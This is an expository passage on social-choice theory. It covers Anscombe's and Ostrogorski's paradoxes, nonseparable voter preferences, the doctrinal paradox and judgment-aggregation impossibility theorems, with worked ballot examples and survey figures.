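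The threshold can't be much lower. Suppose there are 101 voters and 101 issues, 51 of the voters lose on 51 issues each, and the other 50 voters never lose. If the losses are spread evenly over the issues, the winning sides average about 74.5% of the voters, and a majority of the voters still lose on most issues. The follow-up paper *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984) generalizes the rule using two fractions, α and β. If the winning sides average at least 1 − αβ of the voters, at most a fraction β of the voters can lose on more than a fraction α of the issues. For example, if the winning sides average five-sixths of the voters, at most a third of the voters can lose on most issues.

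Baharav and colleagues show that Ostrogorski's paradox can't occur if voters share the same weights and the majority on every issue is at least three-fourths. The average majority on any subset of the issues is then at least three-fourths, so Anscombe's paradox can't occur there. An average of three-fourths across all the issues isn't enough to rule out Ostrogorski's paradox, because a few near-unanimous issues can raise the average while others are close.

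When voters weight the issues differently, majority voting can fail even if the issues are independent. Suppose four voters cast the ballots NYYY, YNYY, YYNY and YYYN. Every issue passes 3–1, and every voter wins on three of the four issues. But if each voter gives a weight of 4 to the issue they lost and 1 to each of the others, they all prefer NNNN to YYYY, by 4 to 3.

Another guarantee depends on the pattern of ballots instead of the size of the majorities. Ballots are *single-switch* if we can order the issues, and reword some to swap yes and no, so that no voter changes answer more than once from the first issue to the last. YYYNN and NNNNY each switch once, but YNNYY switches twice. A left-right spectrum could produce such a pattern, with left-wing voters supporting the measures from the left end up to some point and right-wing voters supporting those from the right end.

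Laffond and Lainé proved in 2006 that the majority combination is a Condorcet winner when ballots are single-switch and weights are equal. Baharav and colleagues simplified the proof and extended it to any weights that all voters share. The proof first shows that the majority combination, c, never loses to its opposite. As before, yes is +1 and no is −1.

1. Once the issues are in order, each ballot either has yes on the first i issues and no on the rest, which we call e_i, or is the opposite of such a ballot. Let x_i be the number of e_i ballots minus the number of opposite ballots.
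2. Let m_i be the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes on issue i. Between issues i and i + 1, only e_i ballots and their opposites change answer, so m_i − m_(i+1) = 2x_i. This also works for the last issue if we define m_(p+1) as −m_1.
3. Let s_i be the weight of the issues on which e_i agrees with c minus the weight of those on which it disagrees. The number of voters who prefer c to its opposite, minus the number who prefer the opposite, is Σ x_i sgn(s_i), where sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero.
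4. Replacing x_i using step 2 and regrouping the terms turns this into ½ Σ m_i [sgn(s_i) − sgn(s_(i−1))], where s_0 is the score of the all-no ballot.
5. Going from e_(i−1) to e_i changes the answer on issue i from no to yes. This raises the score if c answers yes on that issue and lowers it if c answers no. Since c answers yes when m_i is positive and no when it is negative, no term in the sum is negative.

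So c can't trail its opposite. For any other rival, we can drop the issues on which it agrees with c. The shortened ballots are still single-switch, so the same argument applies.

With three issues, the eight possible ballots form four pairs of opposites: YYY and NNN, YNN and NYY, NYN and YNY, and NNY and YYN. The ballots cast are single-switch exactly when both ballots in at least one pair are missing. Anscombe's example contains a ballot from every pair, so it is not single-switch.

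Four ballots are enough to break the single-switch condition, and a large electorate will nearly always contain four that do. Baharav and colleagues prove that the chance that random ballots are single-switch falls to zero as the numbers of voters and issues grow. A set of ballots that isn't single-switch doesn't always produce a paradox, but Laffond and Lainé showed that adding copies of some of those ballots or their opposites can make the majority combination lose to a rival.

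Benoît and Kornhauser describe a third safe case, in which all voters rank the issues in the same order of importance and care about each one more than all the less important ones combined. They report that seat-by-seat plurality voting is then always efficient. For yes-or-no issues, the majority combination is also a Condorcet winner, because each voter compares it with a rival only on the most important issue where the two differ, and a majority prefers the majority combination's answer there. This holds for any pattern of ballots and any size of majority, but few electorates are likely to agree so closely on priorities.

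### Checking for a Condorcet winner

When none of these guarantees applies, we can compare the majority combination with its rivals directly. With three issues we need to check only four rivals, because the majority combination always beats the three that differ from it on one issue. But the number of rivals roughly doubles with each extra issue. Baharav and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a Condorcet winner is co-NP-hard, even with equal weights and an odd number of voters. So no method can stay fast for every set of ballots as the numbers of voters and issues grow, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

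The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is to decide, given n ballots, whether there is a combination that all n voters prefer to yes on everything. If some issue has no yes votes, such a combination clearly exists. Otherwise, the proof adds n − 1 voters who want yes on everything. Every issue now has at least n yes votes out of 2n − 1, so yes on everything is the majority combination. The added voters never prefer a rival, so a rival can beat yes on everything only if all n original voters prefer it. Any fast way to check for a Condorcet winner would therefore also solve the original problem.

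Baharav and colleagues see a positive side to this, since opponents of the majority combination would also struggle to find a rival that beats it. This offers limited reassurance, because the result concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows, and a computer can check every rival on an ordinary ballot with a dozen issues. A more serious obstacle in practice is that yes-or-no ballots don't record how much each voter cares about each issue.

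### Counting weights instead of voters

If voters did report their weights, the group could choose the answer with the most total weight on each issue. Baharav and colleagues define the majority this way when voters have their own weights. Under this definition, a Condorcet winner may differ from the majority combination, and single-switch ballots no longer guarantee that the majority combination is safe.

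Their construction gives an example with thirteen voters and two issues, where every voter cares more about the first issue than the second. Six voters want YY and give 70% of their weight to the first issue. The other seven want NY and give it about 51%. When votes are weighted, yes wins the first issue by 4.2 to 3.6, and everyone wants yes on the second, so the outcome is YY. But seven voters want no on the first issue, so NY beats YY by 7–6.

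Counting each voter equally on each issue also gives NY. The flipping argument doesn't depend on weights, so the majority combination is still the only possible Condorcet winner when each voter counts equally. Baharav and colleagues also find that when voters share the same weights, there is always a combination that has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the majority combination on more than half of the total weight. This is not guaranteed when voters have individual weights.

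Counting by weight helps the three voters who want YYN, YNY and NYY, if each gives a weight of 5 to the issue they want to fail and 2 to each of the others. No then wins every issue by 5 to 4, and all three voters prefer the outcome, NNN, to YYY. But NNN still isn't a Condorcet winner, since YNN beats it 2–1. The method also relies on voters reporting their weights honestly. Voter 1 wants the first issue to pass, and could report a weight of 4 on it instead of 2. Yes would then win that issue by 6 to 5, and voter 1 would get YNN, worth 7 to them, instead of NNN, worth 5.

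## What goes wrong when a voter's choice on one issue depends on another?

When preferences are separable, everyone in the majority on an issue prefers that answer whatever the group decides on the other issues. Voters with nonseparable preferences may vote for one answer and then prefer the opposite once they see the other results. This can happen even if everyone votes sincerely.

In an example from Lang and Xia, five voters decide whether to build a swimming pool (S) and a tennis court (T).

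| Rank | Voters 1 and 2 | Voters 3 and 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S only | T only | both |
| 2 | T only | S only | S only |
| 3 | neither | neither | T only |
| 4 | both | both | neither |

Voters 1, 2 and 5 vote for the pool, and voters 3, 4 and 5 vote for the court. Both proposals pass 3–2, but building both is the worst result for four of the five voters. It is the Condorcet loser, losing 4–1 to each of the other combinations. The pool alone is the Condorcet winner, beating the court alone 3–2, building both 4–1 and building neither 5–0.

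The same ballots could come from voters who like the result. Suppose voters 1 and 2 rank the combinations, from best to worst, as S only, both, neither, T only, while voters 3 and 4 rank them as T only, both, neither, S only. These rankings are separable and leave every ballot unchanged, but building both is now the Condorcet winner.

Issue-by-issue majority still matches the most individual answers, six out of ten. But in the original example, voters regret four of those six answers. Voter 1 wanted the pool and got it, but would rather not have it now that the court is also going ahead.

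### Why copying a favorite is optimistic

Voter 1 votes for the pool because it is part of their favorite combination, but they want it only if the court fails. Suppose voter 1 values the four combinations at 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, and has the deciding vote on the pool. Voting yes gives them 3 instead of 1 if the court fails, but 0 instead of 2 if it passes. So yes is the better vote only if the court is more likely to fail than pass. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, call this kind of difficulty the political exposure problem.

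Having voters make a fixed assumption about the other issue doesn't help. If voters 1 to 4 assume the other facility won't be built, they all vote yes on both, and both pass 5–0. If they assume it will be built, they all vote no on both, and the town builds nothing, although all five voters prefer either facility alone to neither. A voter who knew the other ballots could do better. For example, voter 1 could vote against the pool and get the court alone.

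Lang and Xia note that experiments by Plott and Levine support the assumption that voters copy their favorite, but they still consider it arbitrary. They give the example of a voter with this ranking:

YYY > NNN > NNY > NYN > NYY > YNN > YNY > YYN.

This voter wants the first issue to pass only if the other two do. Voting yes on it can lead to their favorite combination, but if either of the others fails, it can lead to one of their three least favorite. Lang and Xia argue that only a very optimistic voter would vote yes without a reason to expect the other two to pass.

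### How bad the result can be

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when some voters have nonseparable preferences, issue-by-issue majority voting can fail to select a Condorcet winner or can select a Condorcet loser. They also report a real case of such a paradox from an internet vote. In their most extreme three-issue example, every voter ranks the winning combination last.

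*Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives a similar example. Dave, Mike and Pete are choosing what to buy for their apartment. Dave's favorite combination is a grill and a foosball table, Mike's is the table and faster internet, and Pete's is the grill and the internet. All three prefer any two purchases to any one, any one to none, and none to all three, which they can't afford. Each purchase passes 2–1, so they buy everything, which each of them ranks last of the eight possible combinations.

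With two issues, the winning combination is always somebody's favorite, but it may be the favorite of only one voter, however large the electorate. Suppose the parking vote has 25,461 voters: 12,730 with Dave's original preferences, 12,730 with Mike's, and Pete. Both proposals fail by one vote, and everyone except Pete gets their last choice.

Even when each issue is decided by a large majority, most voters may rank the winning combination last. Suppose 48 of 100 voters want both the pool and the court, 26 want only the pool and 26 want only the court. Each passes 74–26, but the 52 voters who wanted only one may rank having both last. If the losing votes, added up across all the issues, number less than half of the voters, the winning combination is the favorite of a majority and so is certain to be a Condorcet winner. If they number more than half, a majority may rank it last. The guarantee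 requires the winning sides to average more than 75% of the vote with two issues and more than 95% with ten.

Sometimes the ballots do suggest that issues are linked. Calaway (2016), in *Building Voters*, gives an invented example of a city voting on a women's soccer team, a men's team and a new stadium:

- 26% vote no on everything, and 24% vote yes on everything.
- 15% vote for the stadium and the women's team, and 15% for the stadium and the men's team.
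- 10% vote for the women's team alone, and 10% for the men's team alone.

Each team fails 49–51 and the stadium passes 54–46, so the city must build a stadium with no team to play in it. Everyone who voted for the stadium also voted for at least one team, which suggests they wanted the stadium only if there was a team.

### How few voters it takes

A single voter with nonseparable preferences can make the group miss a Condorcet winner. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* changes the roommates' preferences in the parking vote to show this, again listing the permit price first and the garage second:

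- Dave: YN > NN > YY > NY
- Mike: NY > NN > YY > YN
- Pete: YY > NN > YN > NY

Only Pete's preferences are nonseparable. Both proposals pass 2–1, so YY wins. But NN, everyone's second choice, beats each of the other combinations 2–1. YY would still win if we added equal numbers of voters who share Dave's and Mike's preferences. With a million of each, everyone except Pete would prefer NN to YY.

If only one voter has nonseparable preferences, the group can't elect a Condorcet loser, provided the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains. If the winning combination is that voter's favorite, everyone in the majority on any given issue prefers the winner to the combination with only that answer changed. If it isn't, the voter lost on at least one issue. Everyone in the majority on that issue has separable preferences, so they all prefer the winner to the combination with only that answer changed.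 In both cases the winner beats at least one other combination. Two voters with nonseparable preferences can be enough to elect a Condorcet loser, as in the original parking vote, where only Dave and Mike had such preferences.

### Random electorates

These examples were built to show what can go wrong. In *How Does Separability Affect The Desirability Of Referendum Election Outcomes?*, Hodge and Schwallier (2006) used computer simulations to test whether such problems also arise in randomly generated elections. They found that highly undesirable outcomes do occur, and that interdependent preferences make them significantly more likely.

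In the smallest case, three voters decide two issues, and each voter is equally likely to have any of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes. The group elects a Condorcet loser only if one voter's favorite is the winning combination, the other two each lose on a different issue, and both rank the winner last. The favorites fall into this pattern with probability 3/8, and each of the two losing voters ranks the winner last with probability 1/3, so the chance is 3/8 × 1/9 = 1/24, or about 4%. By a similar but longer count, the group misses an existing Condorcet winner 13 times in 72, or about 18% of the time. Both figures would be zero if all the voters had separable preferences.

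The chance that the winning combination is every voter's last choice depends heavily on how the rankings are drawn. If three voters rank the eight combinations of three issues at random, the chance is about 1 in 3,700, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of voters grows. It is much higher if each voter, like the roommates, wants exactly two of three purchases and ranks buying all three last because of the cost. If each voter is equally likely to favor any of the three pairs, three voters end up buying all three 2 times in 9. With many voters this outcome is almost certain, because each purchase gets about two-thirds of the vote.

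Drawing every ranking with equal probability therefore almost never produces an electorate with a common budget. For voters who do care about the total cost, Golenbiewski and colleagues prove that there is always a weak Condorcet winner and a weak Condorcet loser when every combination has a different cost. ("Weak" here means that ties are allowed.)

The pool vote illustrates why costs might help. Suppose the pool costs more than the court, and list the combinations from cheapest to most expensive: neither, the court, the pool, both. Each voter likes combinations less the further they are from their favorite in either direction along this list. In such cases, the middle favorite is a Condorcet winner. Two voters favor the court alone, two the pool alone and one both, so the middle favorite is the pool alone, a good compromise that issue-by-issue voting missed.

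### What surveys show

Surveys offer more direct evidence on how often people see issues as linked. *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (Lacy 2001) used a telephone survey of Franklin County, Ohio, and found that much of the public had nonseparable preferences on a wide range of issues. The theory also predicts that question order will affect these people's answers, and two experiments in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) supported this. Nonseparable preferences explained the changes in answers, but political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not.

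The most detailed figures come from *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections* (Lacy and Niou, 2013), which used a 2004 survey of American citizens. Respondents said, for example, what should happen to taxes if the government spent 25% less on education, and if it spent 25% more. The seven possible answers ranged from cutting taxes by half to raising them by half. Anyone who gave different answers to the two questions counted as having nonseparable preferences on taxes. About 620 people answered each question, except the two on guns, which about 450 answered.

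| Pair of issues | First depends on second | Second depends on first |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, education spending | 53.9% | 50.4% |
| Medicare spending, defense spending | 36.1% | 34.5% |
| Immigration, national health care | 24.8% | 18.1% |
| Free trade, privatizing Social Security | 23.5% | 9.9% |
| Assault weapons ban, background checks | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| Same-sex adoption, same-sex marriage | 8.9% | 4.6% |

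The two pairs on the most similar subjects, guns and same-sex couples, had the lowest rates. Someone who supports same-sex marriage probably supports it whatever happens on adoption. At most 13.5% of respondents had nonseparable preferences on marriage and adoption, even assuming nobody saw a link in both directions, compared with the two-thirds expected if all rankings were equally likely. The highest rates were for taxes and spending, where one decision affects what the government can afford on the other.

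The figures are probably too high for a yes-or-no ballot, because a respondent who wanted a 10% tax rise in one case and a 25% rise in the other would count as nonseparable but might vote yes on a tax increase either way. The questions may also have prompted people to see links they wouldn't have considered otherwise. But the survey paired each issue with only one other, so it missed any links to the rest.

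Lang and Xia call separable preferences unlikely in practice, and the survey supports them if this means that every voter's preferences must be separable. But the harm depends on how many voters would change sides and how close the vote is. Given the other results, a majority would reverse the decision on an issue only if the number of voters switching away from the winning answer, minus the number switching to it, exceeded half the winning margin. In Los Angeles County, the water bond lost by 1.6 percentage points, so a net switch of just over 0.8% of voters would have been enough. If the bond had lost by 20 points, the net switch would have had to exceed 10%.

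Links can also cancel out when voters disagree about their direction. In the 2004 survey, 18.5% of respondents wanted Medicare spending to move in the same direction as defense spending, and 17.6% wanted the opposite. Respondents disagreed much less about the link between taxes and education: 46.7% wanted taxes to rise and fall with education spending, and only 7.2% wanted the opposite.

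## When does a consistent group of voters reach an inconsistent decision?

If only voters' preferences link the issues, every combination of decisions is possible, and the group can carry out whichever one wins. Links from logic, law or arithmetic are stricter and rule out some combinations. Issue-by-issue majority voting can then produce a combination that the group can't defend or carry out, even though every ballot was feasible.

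### Three judges and a contract

The standard example is the contract case from the first section, where the defendant is liable exactly when the answers on contract and breach are both yes. Suppose three judges vote as follows.

| | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Y | Y | Y |
| Judge 2 | Y | N | N |
| Judge 3 | N | Y | N |
| Majority | Y | Y | N |

Each judge follows the law, but the majority votes find a contract and a breach and still clear the defendant. Judges 1 and 2 find a contract and judges 1 and 3 find a breach, so only judge 1 finds both. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, credits the example to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on courts and notes that Vacca gave a similar one in 1921. Kornhauser later named it the doctrinal paradox.

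The problem also arises outside the law, and List and Pettit (2002) call the general version the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In one of their examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise so that their company can buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the device, and the third can't bear the loss. Each condition gets a 2–1 majority, yet all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

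The doctrinal paradox isn't rare. If each of three judges is equally likely to cast any of the four feasible ballots, their majority decisions contradict each other in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. As the court grows, the figure approaches 25%, because majorities find both a contract and a breach a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the judges vote for liability. These figures assume that judges vote independently, but real judges hear the same evidence and agree more often.

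### The Condorcet cycle is the same failure

A Condorcet cycle, with majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, becomes a case of issue-by-issue voting if we treat each comparison as an issue.

| | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (A > B > C) | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 2 (C > A > B) | Y | N | N |
| Voter 3 (B > C > A) | N | Y | N |
| Majority | Y | Y | N |

These ballots and their majority combination are the same as the judges'. Only the set of feasible combinations differs. Rankings can produce six of the eight combinations, all except YYN and NNY, while contract law allows only four.

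Grandi fits Ostrogorski's paradox into the same form by adding an issue that asks whether the voter says yes to most of the others. The five ballots from Anscombe's example then become YNNN, NYNN, NNYN, YYYY and YYYY. The majority combination is YYYN, so the group says yes to all three original issues but no to the added one, which asks whether it says yes to most of them.

### The exact test for safety

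A minimal contradiction is a set of answers that can't all hold together, though the rest can if we drop any one of them. The contract case has three such sets. "Contract, breach, not liable" contains three answers, while "liable, no contract" and "liable, no breach" contain two each.

Issue-by-issue majority always produces a feasible combination if and only if no minimal contradiction contains more than two answers. This follows from a general condition for quota rules in Nehring and Puppe's *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (2010). An answer's slack is the largest number of voters who can oppose it without defeating it. With an odd number n of voters, every answer has a slack of (n − 1)/2 under majority rule.

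If all the answers in a contradiction win, the number of voters opposing each one is at most its slack. If the slacks also add up to less than n, at least one voter opposes none of the answers, so that voter's ballot contains the whole contradiction. Every ballot is feasible, so the answers can't all win when their slacks add up to less than n. Two answers have a combined slack of n − 1, so a contradiction between two answers can never win.

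An answer still wins if up to (n − 1)/2 of the n voters reject it. Three answers can therefore take up to 3(n − 1)/2 rejections in total, which is at least n whenever there are three or more voters. This means each voter can reject exactly one answer in the contradiction while every answer in it still wins. Such ballots are feasible because dropping any one answer from a minimal contradiction leaves a consistent set.

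The second half of the argument works with only three voters, so if three consistent voters can never reach an inconsistent decision on a set of issues, no larger odd number can either. Mathematicians call a set of feasible combinations a median space if the issue-by-issue majority of any three members is also a member. Grandi proves the equivalent result in terms of logic, that majority rule always gives a consistent decision exactly when the constraint on ballots can be written as conditions that each involve at most two issues.

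### Two small agendas

Suppose a city votes on whether to sponsor a team and whether to build a stadium, and the law forbids a stadium without a team. If each voter's answers obey the law, the majority result always does too, because the only minimal contradiction, "stadium, no team", contains just two answers. For example, if 51% vote for the stadium, all of them must also vote for the team, so both pass.

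If there is a second team, and the city may build the stadium only when it sponsors at least one of the two, the minimal contradiction is "stadium, no women's team, no men's team", which has three answers. Calaway's invented city, described earlier, reached this contradiction, although none of its voters had voted for a stadium without a team.

The number of issues matters much less than how they are connected. If a town can afford only one of ten projects, majority voting always gives a result within budget, because any two yeses break the budget and so every minimal contradiction is a pair. If it can afford two of three projects, the result can exceed the budget, since the ballots YYN, YNY and NYY pass all three. A result within budget may still not give voters what they want. If three voters each want a different project and the town can afford one, every project fails 1–2 and the town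 builds nothing, although everyone wanted something.

### The List–Pettit theorem

Majority rule fails in the contract case, so perhaps another way of counting the votes would succeed. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet a short list of conditions when the issues include two independent questions and the question of whether both answers are yes. The rule must satisfy the following:

- Universal domain: it works for every possible set of feasible ballots.
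- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which voter cast which ballot.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts an answer depends only on which voters gave that answer, and in the same way for every answer, including yes and no on the same issue.

The group's answers must also be:

- complete, so that the group settles every issue;
- consistent, so that it never accepts both an answer and its opposite;
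- deductively closed, so that it accepts whatever its other answers imply.

The proof relies on counting supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, if two answers have the same number of supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. If an even number of voters splits equally for and against liability, the group must therefore accept both answers, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

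Suppose an odd number n of voters decide on contract, breach and liability, in that order. One votes YYY, one YNN and one NYN, and the rest split equally between YYY and NNN. "Contract", "breach" and "not liable" then each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, so a group that applies the same threshold to each must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting all three, because the defendant would then be liable with no contract and no breach.

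The argument doesn't depend on majority rule, so it also rules out minority rule and any other way of counting. Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge, as List and Pettit concede. A court could, for example, require more votes to answer yes than to answer no. We can then use Nehring and Puppe's condition to work out which quota rules would always give consistent decisions in the contract case.

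Suppose yes needs a votes on the contract, b on the breach and l on liability. The slacks are then n − a, n − b and n − l for yes, and a − 1, b − 1 and l − 1 for no. For "liable, no contract", the slacks add up to less than n only if a ≤ l. For "contract, breach, not liable", they do so only if l ≤ a + b − n. Together these conditions require b to be at least n, and the same reasoning applies to a. The only safe quota rule therefore requires unanimity for every yes. With the three judges, this rule gives no contract, no breach and no liability, although a majority disagrees with two of those answers.

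### When only a dictator will do

Later theorems drop anonymity and identify the sets of issues for which dictatorship is the only acceptable rule. Nehring and Puppe proved one for rules that meet universal domain and systematicity, always give complete and consistent answers, and never drop an answer because it gained a supporter. As List states the result, these rules are all dictatorships exactly when some minimal contradiction has three or more answers. Majority voting can give inconsistent answers under the same condition.

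List's sketch of the proof uses winning groups, the sets of voters whose support is enough for an answer to pass. By systematicity, the same groups win on every answer. Suppose a minimal contradiction includes answers x, y and z, and V and W are two winning groups. Voters in both groups accept x and y but reject z. Voters in V but not W accept x and z but reject y. Voters outside V accept y and z but reject x. All voters accept any other answers in the contradiction.

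All of V supports x, so x wins. The supporters of y include all of W, so y wins too. The group must then reject z, but only the voters in both V and W reject it, so they are a winning group by themselves. Repeating this step shows that the voters who belong to every winning group also form a winning group. There must be at least one such voter. This voter is a dictator, because any set containing them must win. Otherwise, everyone outside the set would form a winning group without this voter.

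Systematicity is a strong assumption, since a group might reasonably want different thresholds for different issues. A weaker condition, independence, requires only that the votes on each issue determine the result on that issue. Dokow and Holzman (2010) studied rules that satisfy independence and follow the voters whenever they all cast the same ballot. They found that every such rule is a dictatorship if and only if the issues meet two conditions.

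One condition, which Nehring and Puppe introduced, is that a chain of implications leads from any answer to any other, where we may hold some other answers fixed at each step. Rankings of three options have this property. If A beats B and we hold fixed that C beats A, then C beats B. If C beats B and we hold fixed that B beats A, then C beats A. If C beats A and we hold fixed that B beats C, then B beats A. The chain leads from "A beats B" to its opposite. In the contract case, chains that start from a no lead only to other noes, which is why a rule that makes yes harder to win can still give consistent decisions there.

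The other condition is that some minimal contradiction becomes consistent when we reverse an even number of its answers. "Contract, breach, not liable" meets this condition, because reversing the answers on contract and breach gives NNN, which is consistent. Rankings meet both conditions, so only a dictatorship works. This is Arrow's theorem for strict rankings.

Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, describes a refinement of Dokow and Holzman's result by Szegedy and Xu that makes it easier to see what the exceptions look like. If a set of yes-or-no issues permits any rule of this kind besides dictatorship, it permits at least one of these:

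- Three voters decide every issue by majority. This works for the town that can afford one project.
- Two voters decide, and on each issue either both must say yes or one yes is enough. In the contract case, requiring both to say yes on every issue works.
- Three voters decide, and yes wins if an odd number of them say yes. This works if, for example, the answer on the third issue must be yes exactly when the first two answers match.

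Under the odd-number rule, an extra yes vote can change the group's decision from yes to no, so the rule is hardly practical. The first two options are more reasonable, but under both, a few voters make all the decisions unless the group extends them to everyone.

### Links hidden in the wording

Voting on what must or may be true, instead of on plain facts, doesn't always let a group avoid these theorems, as Nagai and Ono (2026) show in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*. In their model, a claim may hold in some situations and not in others, and each situation leads to certain others. "Necessarily p" means that p holds in every situation that could come next, and repeating "necessarily" refers to situations further along. They prove that dictatorship can be unavoidable even when every issue is the same claim with "necessarily" repeated a different number of times.

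The simplest version has four situations in a ring, such as the seasons. The issues are whether one well holds water in both winter and spring, in both spring and summer, in both summer and autumn, and in both autumn and winter. If it holds water in winter and spring and also in summer and autumn, it must hold water in spring and summer. Answering yes to the winter-spring and summer-autumn issues but no to the spring-summer issue is therefore a minimal contradiction with three answers.

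The theorem assumes that the rule treats yes and no alike. Otherwise, the group could again require unanimity for every yes, and its answers would match those of a voter who believes the well holds water in exactly the seasons when everyone believes it does. The result is more a warning about wording than a new obstacle, since it shows that issues can be tightly linked even when no explicit rule connects them.

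### Is a rare contradiction acceptable?

Another option would be to accept a rule that only occasionally gives an infeasible result. Filmus reports a theorem that he proved with Alekseev for yes-or-no issues. If voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution, and every feasible ballot is possible, then any rule that decides each issue separately and almost always gives a feasible result must be close to a rule that always does. How close depends on the issues and the distribution but not on the number of voters, so adding voters doesn't remove this restriction.

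Filmus applies the theorem to voters who sort objects into groups by saying, for each pair, whether the two belong together. If A belongs with B, and B with C, then A must belong with C. Filmus proves that if a rule rarely breaks this requirement, and there is no pair for which it almost always answers no, then it must be close to an oligarchy. An oligarchy puts two objects together only when every member of a fixed set of voters does.

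Majority rule can still be consistent nearly all the time when opinion is lopsided. If each judge has a 90% chance of finding a contract and, independently, a 90% chance of finding a breach, a large court will almost certainly answer yes to every question. Majority rule is then close to a rule that gives the same answers whatever the ballots, which the theorem allows. When opinion is evenly divided, contradictions remain common, as in the court that contradicts itself about a quarter of the time.

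### Voters who line up

A group that won't accept a dictator has to give up one of the other conditions. It can keep majority rule if its ballots reliably follow certain patterns. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the paradox disappears under unidimensional alignment, which means that the voters can be ordered from left to right so that, on every issue, all the yes voters are on one side of all the no voters.

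| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract? | N | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Breach? | N | N | N | Y | Y |
| Liable? | N | N | N | Y | Y |

A majority on any issue takes up more than half of the line, starting from one end, so it always includes the middle voter. The majority combination is therefore that voter's ballot, here YNN, and must be feasible. Unanimous regret is also impossible, because somebody voted for the winning combination. Unlike the single-switch condition from earlier, which orders the issues, this condition orders the voters.

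The three judges in the doctrinal paradox can't line up this way. Judge 3 is alone in finding no contract, judge 2 is alone in finding no breach, and judge 1 is alone in finding liability, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, but only two can.

Weaker patterns also guarantee a consistent majority decision. List describes one in which every minimal contradiction contains two answers that no voter gives together. In the contract case, the court can therefore contradict itself only if at least one judge votes YYY, one votes YNN and one votes NYN.

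This approach gives up universal domain. The group has no guarantee that its members will line up, and it may not know whether they do until it counts the votes. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring members' views closer together, but they cite Sunstein's work on group polarization as a reason for doubt.

### Larger majorities

The group could instead accept an answer only if it has more than a fixed share of the votes, and leave the issue open otherwise. If the largest minimal contradiction has k answers, setting that share above (k − 1)/k rules out contradictions. Less than 1/k of the voters then oppose each winning answer. The opponents of any k such answers together make up less than the whole group, so at least one voter supports all k.

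In the contract case, k is 3, so an answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes. Three judges would have to be unanimous, and a panel of nine would need seven votes. List and Pettit's original version used the total number of issues for k. The later version, which List credits to Dietrich and himself, requires a much smaller majority when there are many issues but each contradiction involves only a few of them. For a town that can afford one of ten projects, the original version requires more than 90% of the votes, and the later one requires only a simple majority.

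Under a supermajority rule, the group's answers may be incomplete. Each answer in the doctrinal paradox has exactly two-thirds of the votes, so the judges would decide nothing if the rule required more than two-thirds. The same rule can also accept some answers without accepting their obvious consequence. Suppose four of ten judges vote YYY on contract, breach and liability, three vote YNN and three vote NYN. Contract and breach each get 70% and pass. Liability gets 40% and its denial gets 60%, so the court doesn't rule on liability.

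The court could fix this by also accepting whatever its accepted answers imply, which here means finding the defendant liable. But liability would then pass with 40% support, which violates systematicity. List reports that dropping completeness often leaves only oligarchies if the group keeps independence and must accept everything its judgments imply. Supermajority rules suit groups that can leave questions open, but they work badly for a court, which has to decide the case before it.

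### Deciding by premises or by the conclusion

The court could vote only on contract and breach, then apply the law to the results. Under this premise-based procedure, the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the court votes only on liability, and the defendant is not liable.

The premise-based procedure gives the court a complete and consistent set of answers as long as the premises are independent of one another and settle everything else. It also gives the group reasons for its decision, which List, following Pettit, considers important if people are to challenge the decision or hold the group to it. But the procedure can override a majority on the question that matters most. In the pay example, it would make the employees give up their pay rise even though all three oppose doing so.

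The conclusion-based procedure never does this, but it leaves the group without an official position on the reasons. Because majorities found both a contract and a breach, the court can't explain why it cleared the defendant, and later courts have little to follow. This matters less if the group has to act only once and owes nobody an explanation.

The premise-based procedure also requires the group to agree on what the premises are. A judge who is sure that the defendant shouldn't be liable could start from that and conclude there was no contract or no breach. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that the choice of premises matters for numerical questions too. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two.

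| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

The median is the natural counterpart of majority rule, because most voters consider any lower number too low and any higher number too high. But the median output per worker multiplied by the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Dietrich and List prove a general impossibility theorem for cases with a minimal contradiction among three or more questions, even when the answers aren't yes or no. They recommend the premise-based procedure where some quantities clearly determine the others, but warn that an economy or a climate may have no clear starting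 point.

Voters may also be able to change the verdict by misreporting their views on the premises, which the next section takes up.

### Which procedure is more often right?

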